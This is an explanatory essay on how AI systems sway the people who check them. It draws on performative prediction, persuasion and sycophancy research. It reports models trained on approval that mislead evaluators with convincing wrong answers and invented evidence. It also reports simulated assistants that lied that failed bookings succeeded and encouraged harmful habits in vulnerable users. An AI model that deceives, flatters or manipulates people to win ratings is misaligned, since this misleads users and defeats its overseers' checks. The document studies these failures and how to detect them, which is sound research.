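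Outside mathematics, too, people can check a checker without relying on yet another system if its reports lead to something they can examine themselves, such as a line in a bank statement or a web address in a transcript. A bank can also test a forgery detector on forgeries it has planted. But if a system checks whether loan refusals were right, agreement from other systems can't replace such a test, however many agree. The bank would have to lend to some of the refused applicants and wait to see who repays.

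## What happens to checking when the system influences the person who checks?

A check is informative only if the checker would notice when the system is wrong. If the system's answers shape her judgement, she may make the same mistakes it does and approve them, feeling as sure as ever.

This problem is separate from not knowing how the system works. The loan officer can be persuaded even by a system whose every weight an engineer could explain. A Lean proof can be checked without understanding the model that wrote it, because Lean's kernel applies fixed rules that the model can't influence. Checking the system's forecasts against whether borrowers repay avoids relying on the loan officer's opinion, but a forecast can also affect whether they repay.

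### What an approval is worth

Suppose the bank's system answers questions about loan files and is right 70% of the time. The officer checks every answer. She approves 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, she approves 630 right ones and 60 wrong ones, so 91% of the answers she approves (630 of 690) are right.

Suppose she comes to rely on the system. For 60% of the answers she adopts its verdict, which is always that its answer is right, and she judges the other 40% as before. She now approves 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 96% of the right answers and 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 68% of the wrong ones.

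| | She judges every answer herself | She adopts the system's verdict 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers she approves | 90% | 96% |
| Wrong answers she approves | 20% | 68% |
| Wrong answers she catches, out of 300 | 240 | 96 |
| Chance that an approved answer is right | 91% | 77% |

Judging by the system's record alone, an answer has a 70% chance of being good. Her approval used to raise that chance by 21 percentage points and now raises it by 7. She has no reason to feel less sure, because an opinion she took from the system feels like any other. She even rejects fewer good answers than before.

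A second officer may not help much. If two officers judge every answer independently, an answer that both approve is right 98% of the time. If both adopt the system's verdict on the same 60% of answers, that falls to 78%, only one percentage point better than with a single officer.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The bank could ignore the officer's opinion and compare the system's forecasts with what borrowers do, but the forecasts can affect what borrowers do. If the bank charges a higher interest rate to applicants whom the system rates as risky, the higher rate makes them more likely to default, which makes the forecast look right. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example and calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. A performative prediction can also make itself false. The survey *Dissecting Performative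 Prediction* (2026) mentions customers who change their financial details to suit a credit model, until the model no longer works.

Machine learning usually assumes that a model's cases come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues drop this assumption. They write *D*(*θ*) for the distribution of cases that results when people act on the predictions of a model with weights *θ*, and ℓ(*Z*; *θ*) for that model's error on a case *Z*. The model's performative risk is its average error on the cases it helps to bring about:

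PR(*θ*) = E\_{*Z* ∼ *D*(*θ*)} [ℓ(*Z*; *θ*)]

The weights appear twice in this formula, so the risk can fall either because the model predicts the cases better or because its predictions change the cases in ways that make them easier to predict.

Suppose 6% of a group of borrowers would default at the ordinary interest rate, but the bank charges more interest when it forecasts more defaults, so a forecast of *p* adds 0.4*p* to the default rate. The bank forecasts 6% and sees 8.4% default. It retrains the model, forecasts 8.4% and sees 9.4% default. With more retraining, the forecast settles at 10%, and 10% default. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining no longer changes it. Its forecasts now match the default rate, even though they cause four of every ten defaults.

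A stable model isn't necessarily a good one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which methods for finding a stable model lead to the model with the highest performative risk.

An accurate forecast also doesn't always get the best score. Forecasts are often scored by squared error, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with a default counted as 1 and repayment as 0. The accurate forecast of 10% has an expected squared error of 0.09. A forecast of 0% would be false, since 6% would still default, but its expected squared error is only 0.06. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that this can happen with every scoring rule designed to reward honest forecasts. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect the world, the forecast with the best expected score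 is almost never the honest one.

The false forecast in this example happens to help the borrowers, but squared error rewards near-certain ruin just as much as near-certain repayment. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* raises the same concern about oracles, AI systems that only answer questions, because an oracle scored on accuracy has an incentive to make the world more predictable.

### Two accurate forecasts of a bank run

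Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. In a simplified version, any forecast below 50% keeps most depositors calm, and a run follows 10% of the time. Any higher forecast alarms them, and a run follows 90% of the time.

The system can now say "10%" and be exactly right, or say "90%" and be exactly right. The expected squared errors are also equal:

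"10%": 0.1 × (1 − 0.1)² + 0.9 × (0 − 0.1)² = 0.081 + 0.009 = 0.09

"90%": 0.9 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.009 + 0.081 = 0.09

Across 100 such banks, the first forecast leads to about 10 runs and the second to about 90. An auditor who compares forecasts with outcomes would find both records perfect, and could not tell from the second that 80 of the runs were avoidable.

In the original version, the chance of a run rises smoothly with the forecast, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate. Economists proved in 1954 that a public forecast can stay accurate after people have read it. Heitzig (2026) argues in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* that the problem is that there are usually several such forecasts, so an oracle that picks one is helping to decide what happens to other people.

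Heitzig would remove the choice by having the oracle report a set of forecasts according to a fixed rule. The set starts with the chance of a run if the oracle declines to answer. The oracle then adds the chance of a run if people acted on any part of the set so far, and repeats this step until it produces no new forecasts. If silence leads to a run 10% of the time, the set contains only 10%. A second version of the rule also includes every other self-fulfilling forecast, such as 90%, which would at least show readers that the outcome depends on them. Both versions rely on the oracle's own estimates of how people would react, which the bank's depositors cannot check.

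An experiment by Naito and Shirado (2026) shows how a system can build up a track record without predicting anything. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, they told 201 people that an AI system would predict their choices in a five-round game. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if the system had predicted that the person would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. In fact there was no predictor. Half the participants always got the prediction "both boxes" and the other half always got "only Box B".

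Over the five rounds, the accuracy of these fixed predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, because more and more people in the group predicted to take both boxes did so. They kept finding Box B empty, which gave them a good reason to take both, so the result doesn't show that they had come to believe in the system. But to an observer with only the record, the predictor would seem to be learning.

### How training produces influence nobody intended

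An AI system can influence people even if its developer doesn't want it to. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the example of a news service that trains a model to predict what users will click. The model's accuracy can rise because its predictions improve, or because the articles it chooses make users more predictable or drive away the unpredictable ones. Auto-induced distributional shift is the paper's term for a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs.

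Krueger and colleagues tested when a learning procedure would take advantage of such a shift. In one test, a program had to guess two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the best guess for each was zero. But guessing above 0.5 for the second number made the first one easier to predict in the next round. Under ordinary training, the program almost never did this. They then kept the scoring rule the same but added an outer loop, which trained copies of the program side by side and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. With many copies, the programs often learned to guess above 0.5 for the second number, because it made later rounds easier.

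In a simulated news service, the outer loop made predictions more accurate and also made users' interests change faster. Krueger and colleagues built the possibility of such changes into the simulation, so it can't show how large the effect is in real services. It does show that auditors can't tell from the scoring rule alone whether training will reward influence.

The same difficulty arises when a system learns to satisfy people whose preferences it can change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an imagined system that can show conspiracy theories to a man, Bob. Bob doesn't want to see them and would rate the first at −100. But it would turn him into a believer, and he would then rate each further one at +100. If training maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each showing, converting him produces a positive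 total from the third showing onwards.

A system that used only Bob's initial preferences would protect him if he started as a sceptic, but if he started as a believer, it would keep him one even if he would otherwise have changed his mind on his own. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what a system should aim for when preferences change. Each either permits influence that people may not want or is so cautious that the system should often do nothing.

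Two experiments from 2024 tested for such effects in language models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Because constant human rating is expensive, they used automatic substitutes for human approval during training. People then judged answers from before and after the training without knowing which were which.

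Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes each to judge answers about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each computer program, which they could run and test. Training raised approval by between 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points but barely raised the share of correct answers. On questions that both versions of the model got wrong, evaluators approved many more of the trained model's answers:

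| Task and training reward | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, reward based on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, reward based on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators were still careful, spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier model's (558 seconds compared with 540). But the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test the students wrote, while the earlier model's usually failed the first one. On the reading questions, the trained model backed its wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence.

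Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for answers that were actually correct. These models got more answers right and misled evaluators far less often, so the problem probably came from rewarding approval instead of correctness, not from reinforcement learning in general. The researchers also tried a more powerful version of a probe that had almost perfectly detected errors in a deliberately sabotaged model, but it did little better than guessing in this study. The size of the effect may not carry over to other settings, because the models were small even for 2024 and evaluators had only three minutes to check a long passage.

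In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing users. In one setting, the booking tool failed when the assistant tried to book a ticket. Users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

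In another setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful habits. Only 2% of them would reward encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were the same as before training, probably because those tests didn't contain the cues it had learned. An average over all users would also hide most of the harm, since the model behaved well in about 98% or more of conversations.

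These users were artificial, but a later incident involved real ones. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it, because the model flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had weakened the reward that had been limiting flattery. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with users, although some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. The incident is evidence that user ratings can reward flattery in practice, but not that the model singled out vulnerable users, as the one in the simulation did.

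### Informing and undermining

An obvious objection is that all advice influences people. Heitzig points out that people consult an oracle because they want its answer to influence them. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a collision alarm, which makes its own predictions false by getting drivers to brake. People who ask about future risks generally want forecasts that prompt someone to prevent the predicted events, which *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) calls self-negating prophecies.

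So influence can help or harm checking, depending on how closely it tracks whether the answer is right. When the officer judged alone, she was 4.5 times as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one (90% against 20%). Adopting the system's verdict lowered that ratio to 1.4. Suppose instead that the system points to the line in the bank statement that supports each answer, and that she looks it up. She might then approve 98% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. The ratio would rise to 9.8, making her approval better evidence than when she judged alone, and an approved answer would be right 96% of the time.

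The bank can measure this ratio only with files where it knows the right answer. For other files, it could ask the system to argue for the opposite conclusion and show that version to different officers. If the officers find both versions equally convincing, the arguments are persuading them for reasons unrelated to the truth. If they find one version more convincing, that is weaker evidence that its conclusion is right, because that side may just be easier to argue.

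Questions about what someone should want have no answer key at all. Carroll and colleagues suggest comparing the system's influence with what would have happened without it. They call a system's behaviour unambiguously desirable if the person would prefer it to inaction from every point of view they could come to hold:

EU\_*θ*(*π*) ≥ EU\_*θ*(*π*₀) for every *θ*

Here *θ* is one of the person's possible states of mind, *π* is the system's behaviour, *π*₀ is doing nothing, and EU\_*θ* is the expected value of the results as judged from that state of mind. In Bob's case, the sceptic objects to every conspiracy theory, so only inaction passes. The test would also rule out much influence that people would have objected to beforehand but end up welcoming. It is therefore more useful for identifying clearly acceptable influence than for deciding difficult cases.

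### Ways to restore independence

The simplest remedy is for the officer to record her own verdict before she sees the system's. Any errors in that first verdict are her own, not the system's, so if she later changes her mind, the bank should keep both her first verdict and her revised one.

The bank could also measure how far the system sways her by choosing at random which files she judges before seeing its answer. In the example above, her verdict would match the system's answer 69% of the time on those files and about 88% of the time on the rest. The bank could calculate this difference without knowing which answers were right, but it would need to include some files with known answers to find out whether the system's influence was making her judgement better or worse.

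Judging first takes time, and she can't do it when she has to judge the system's own work. Wen's evaluators, for example, couldn't assess a program before seeing it. Judging first also doesn't help with questions too hard for her to answer alone, which are often the ones the bank wanted the system for.

The equivalent for forecasts is a control group in which nobody acts on the forecasts. The bank could charge the ordinary interest rate to a random sample of the borrowers it would normally charge more. In the earlier example, 6% of them would default instead of 10%, and the bank would learn that its forecasts were causing the difference. A newspaper could withhold its forecasts for some banks at random, though panic at one bank might spread to those in the control group.

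*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes how to train a counterfactual oracle, an AI system that answers questions. On rare, randomly chosen occasions, the oracle's answer goes to an automatic scorer and no person ever reads it. The oracle earns a reward only on those occasions, so it can't gain anything by influencing its readers.

They tried this with a small network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero on the hidden predictions but not on the public ones, because it had learned to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer. Heitzig objects that such a prediction no longer describes the reader's situation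 once someone reads it. To predict what will happen after publication, an operator would still have to estimate the effect of publishing.

Some answers can't be scored until someone has acted on them. If an oracle recommends a research project, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both that project and one chosen at random, then comparing the results. One pair would be weak evidence, because either project could succeed by luck, but many pairs would show whether the recommendations were worth following.

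Outside judges are independent only if the system doesn't sway them in the same way. Wen's evaluators were outsiders with no history of relying on the model, and it still misled them. Williams and colleagues used another AI model as a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant learned to talk users out of them instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The judge was less likely to object to that. An outside judge is more useful with evidence the system didn't write or select, such as the log of the booking tool's failure.

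Developers could also try to remove the incentive during training. Krueger and colleagues moved their programs between separate copies of the environment, so a program that changed one copy wouldn't be there to benefit. This worked in their simple tests but not in the simulated news service. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a stricter separation, in which a predictor learns from a fixed set of data and the effects of its answers never influence its training or the choice of later predictors.

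The last condition may be the hardest to meet. A developer that keeps the models its customers like and drops the rest is running something much like the outer loop in Krueger's experiment, even if each model learned only from fixed data. A system with no incentive to influence anyone can also do so by accident. After a year of reading its answers, the officer may have come to judge loan files by the system's standards. Having her judge the next file before she sees the system's answer would then keep that answer from swaying her, but the earlier answers would still strongly influence her verdict.

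## How much do AI systems change their users' beliefs and judgement, and do users notice?

A chatbot that is trying to persuade someone can move their political opinion by about ten points on a 100-point scale in under ten minutes, although most of the change fades within months. The effect was about a tenth as large when researchers had a chatbot slip persuasion into everyday use. People often don't notice the influence, and in several experiments they described biased or flattering systems as fair.

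Most of this evidence is about politics and personal life. Few researchers seem to have followed anyone like the loan officer, who reads one system's answers every working day for a year, so any estimate of the system's effect on her has to come from studies of other people.

### Persuasion in a single conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion. In these experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to win them over to a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The leading models of the time moved opinions by roughly 9 to 12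 points.

Talking with a model was more persuasive than reading its arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues report that a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved participants' views by 6.1 points, while a conversation with it moved them by about 9.

The researchers also tested ways to make a model more persuasive. One method used a reward model trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot wrote at least 12 replies at each turn, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. Another method trained the chatbot to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations.

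| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A reward model picks the replies (open models) | +2.3 | Share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points |
| Training on persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, which could be chance | Share rose by 4.9 percentage points |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 | Share fell by 12.5 percentage points |
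| An instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | Share fell from 78% to 62% in the newer GPT-4o |
| Ten times as much computing in the first stage of training | +1.6 | Share rose among models with the same later training |

Telling the model about the person it was talking to added only 0.4 points, although many people worry about tailored messages. The reward model made a small open model about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, so an organisation could build a persuasive chatbot without a leading developer's resources.

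Most changes that made models more persuasive also made them offer more factual claims. Across all the conversations, 81% of claims were accurate, but the share tended to be lower for the most persuasive models and instructions. The false claims were probably a side effect of making more claims, rather than the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. They estimated that a chatbot combining all the changes that increased persuasion would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who disagreed at first, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

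Opinions about candidates may be harder to change. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, describe an experiment published in *Nature* with more than 2,000 participants. Talking for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The people included the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The models moved opinions by about 14 points and the debaters by 8.3. But when the researchers limited the models to the debaters' message length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had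 practised against the AI. The unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted ones about 12.

Participants were poor judges of whether these claims were true. Their sense that the other side had lied or made things up barely correlated with the share of its claims that were false (0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). False claims were linked as strongly as true ones to participants feeling they had learned a lot.

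Most of the effect wore off. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

The change can still matter if people act on it straight away. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on both what people did and what they thought. In the contest with human experts, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with a model raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for a conversation with a professional fundraiser. Neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

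Persuasion can also make beliefs more accurate. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with a model that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which talking to AI increased people's political knowledge as much as searching the internet did. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite later work by Costello's group showing that models can talk people into conspiracy theories. A model's ability to change minds is therefore weak evidence about whether it makes people's beliefs more accurate.

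### Persuasion in everyday use

Researchers paid the people in these experiments to talk to a chatbot that argued with them about politics, which few people do by choice. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, they gave a random group a version with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The others kept the ordinary version, and eight weeks later some of them had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

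| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in opinion on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Increase in the sense that the chatbot was trying to persuade, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

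The hidden effect is small and may be close to zero, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0 to 0.069. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that it grew over time.

One reason is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up the subject. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news to the home page to create more openings. When the subject did come up, the chatbot typically spent about 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who encountered the arguments was about 0.07 standard deviations, still far below 0.36.

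Users rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it about as much and used it about as often during the eight weeks. A company that tried this might lose some customers, which gives it a reason not to. However, the differences were too small for an individual user to be confident that anything was wrong.

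The chatbot might have had more effect if it had been less restrained, or if it had been trained to be persuasive rather than just instructed to be. But the researchers chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views, and views on a more familiar issue would probably have been harder to change.

The experiment is only partly reassuring for the bank. It found no sign that people with more exposure changed their minds more, but even the most exposed third had fewer than two persuasive conversations on average. The bank's system has an opportunity to persuade the officer on every file, because the officer asks for its assessment each time.

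### Writing with an assistant that takes sides

An AI system can influence people without arguing with them. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone. The rest had an assistant that suggested how to continue their text, and the researchers had secretly set it to favour either the view that social media is good or the view that it is bad. The assistant's opinion affected both what people wrote and what they said about social media in a survey afterwards. The researchers call this *latent persuasion* because the assistant only makes one view easier to express than another.

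Two later experiments with 2,582 people covered topics such as the death penalty and voting rights for people with criminal convictions. According to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, participants moved about half a point towards the assistant's view on a five-point scale, even when they did not accept its suggestions. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports that suggestions influenced people more when they appeared during writing than when people read them as ordinary text.

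A single openly persuasive conversation in the basic income experiment also shifted opinions by about half a point, though the comparison is rough because the topics and participants differed. People in that conversation could tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, whereas most people who used the writing assistant didn't notice its bias or its influence on them. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reports that most of them called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

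Mor Naaman, who worked on the 2023 study and its successors, told Scientific American that his team had warned people before and after the task that the AI was biased, "and nothing helped".

People may not notice an AI system's influence because they choose, or at least can change, every word. *Reactive Writers* (2026) reports that people who wrote with an AI system felt in control and denied that it had influenced them. But people may not use that control much. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers edited the opinion paragraphs an AI system wrote for them only 23% of the time.

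Someone who calls the suggestions balanced may have considered them and found them convincing, so that answer alone doesn't prove they were misled. The better evidence is that people's opinions moved towards whichever side the researchers had picked, while most didn't recognise the influence. But the researchers deliberately gave the assistants a strong bias and measured opinions soon after the task. Ordinary assistants may be less biased, and the effect may fade as it did in the persuasion experiments.

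Whenever the system drafts the reasons for a refusal, the officer reads the draft and can edit it. But by the time she finishes reading, she may have adopted its assessment of the shopkeeper.

### Flattery

Some systems influence people by agreeing with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

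The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. Those who talked to the flattering model were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the conflict. They also rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again.

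This may be because the flattering model mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. Participants didn't seem to see this as one-sided, since they often described flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", according to The Transmitter.

These experiments measured what people intended to do after one exchange, not whether they later made up with the other person. Some participants may also have been right not to apologise. But the model had only their side of the story, so its support was poor evidence of whether they were right.

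Users sometimes notice flattery. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), chatbots moved towards participants' opinions over several rounds of discussion. Participants noticed the movement but thought it was much smaller than it was. On a nine-point scale, they rated the chatbot's flattery at about 4.5 on average, slightly below the neutral midpoint.

Studies that measure only changes of opinion could miss the effect of flattery, which can make people more certain of what they already think. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), a study of 83 people, 59% changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them. The figure was 33% for a chatbot that reinforced their view, close to the 31% for a balanced one.

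### What happens in real conversations

Experiments can show that influence is possible, but not how often it occurs in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked at 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude in one week of December 2025. AI models read and classified the conversations so that the researchers didn't have to see them. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could undermine someone's judgement:

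- It could distort the user's beliefs, for example if the model confirmed that strangers were conspiring against them.
- It could replace the user's value judgements, for example if the model declared a partner "toxic" and the user accepted the verdict.
- It could take over the user's actions, for example if the model wrote messages to a partner that the user sent unchanged.

The first was the most common severe problem, occurring in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). The other two each occurred in more than one in 10,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three problems, compared with under 1% of those about software.

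These figures count conversations that *could* have undermined someone's judgement. Far fewer conversations showed signs that this had happened. The user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and to have taken an action that did not reflect their own values in 0.018%. Some users who had sent messages the model wrote came back to say things like "it wasn't me". Those who had adopted false beliefs mostly went on believing them.

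The researchers also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share of thumbs up was higher than average in conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems, and in those where users had apparently adopted a false belief. It was below average only where there were signs, often including regret, that the model had actually distorted a user's value judgements or actions. User ratings may therefore reflect harm that people recognise, but they miss cases where users don't realise they are wrong.

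The share of rated conversations with such problems rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't determine why. The models may have changed, users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

Rates this low are hard to measure. A reader of *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage*, Anthropic's summary of the study, suspected that the rate of false alarms might exceed them. The study's results imply about 760 severe cases of distorted belief per million conversations. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, about 500 of those 760 would be false alarms. The classifier was within one severity level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but this check is too coarse to rule out such an error. The study could also have missed cases, since it analysed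 each conversation separately and had no data on what people did afterwards.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes another study of Claude users, with more favourable results. A Stanford University group analysed roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. In nearly three-quarters of them, people set the direction, and they usually adapted Claude's output rather than using it unchanged. But in more than half of the conversations, people gave Claude work that affected others or was hard to undo, and users varied in how well they understood what they got back.

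### Accepting wrong advice

The bank's main concern is whether the officer will accept a wrong recommendation. Psychologists were studying *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine against other available evidence, long before chatbots. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task. Students with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse than students without one. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and followed its advice even when it contradicted instruments they knew to be fully reliable.

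Experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly. The experiment only compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it can't show how many mistakes the radiologists would have made on their own.

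A fluent explanation seems to make an AI system's answer look more reliable without making its errors easier to see. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept a system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Kim and colleagues found the same with language models in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), an experiment with 308 people.

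But the details of the explanation matter. Kim's participants relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with help from an AI system. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when a maze was hard to solve unaided and the explanation made the answer much easier to check.

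So pointing the officer to a line in a bank statement should help her more than a paragraph about the applicant's "overall risk profile", which may only make her more willing to agree. It should also help if she judges the file herself before seeing the system's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested measures of this kind with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), and found that they reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did. People liked the most effective measures least, so their preferences, as with flattery, are a poor guide to what helps them judge.

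### Misjudging the effect on one's own work

People can also be wrong about whether a system is helping them. METR ran an experiment with 16 experienced programmers who were working on large open-source projects they knew well. For each of 246 real tasks, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025).

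Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they thought AI had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took them 19% longer with AI. Suppose a task would take 100 minutes without AI. With AI, it would take 119, but a programmer who thought AI had saved 20% would estimate that the task would have taken about 149 minutes without it.

The programmers had years of experience on their own projects, and they were judging something simple, time. The officer would find it harder to judge whether the system has improved her decisions, since she never learns how most refused applicants would have done. But 16 programmers is a small group, and the result doesn't show that people in other jobs make the same mistake.

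The slowdown itself is out of date. METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 and reported in February 2026 that AI seemed to shorten tasks by 18% for programmers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits. Both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. The results were also hard to interpret, because some programmers wouldn't take part if they had to work without AI, and others held back the tasks they most wanted to use it for. METR thought programmers were probably gaining more from AI than in early 2025, but couldn't say how much.

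METR has since started to analyse how people use Claude for programming. Anthropic reports that in the early results, newer models save considerably more time than older ones. The method relies on Claude's guesses of how long each task would have taken without AI. METR compared such guesses with known times from an earlier study and found they were correlated. None of this later work establishes whether programmers have become better at judging how much time AI saves them.

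Some of the harm may fall on other people, where the user is even less likely to notice it. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data from the software company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Individual output had risen, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster.

### Slow influence on a whole population

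None of these experiments can detect a small, steady change in what everyone believes. The longest continuous influence they tested lasted eight weeks. A much weaker effect might add up over several years, or people might correct for it as they hear other views. The fading seen in the follow-ups doesn't show which would happen, because a follow-up measures what remains after one conversation, whereas people keep talking to the systems they use.

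Detecting small effects also requires very large studies. The basic income experiment, with results from 2,566 people, could only just distinguish an effect of 0.034 standard deviations from zero. To detect an effect of 0.01 equally well, it would have needed about 30,000 participants, all using the chatbot for eight weeks. An effect of that size would hardly matter to one person, but it could matter in a close election if it pushed millions of people the same way.

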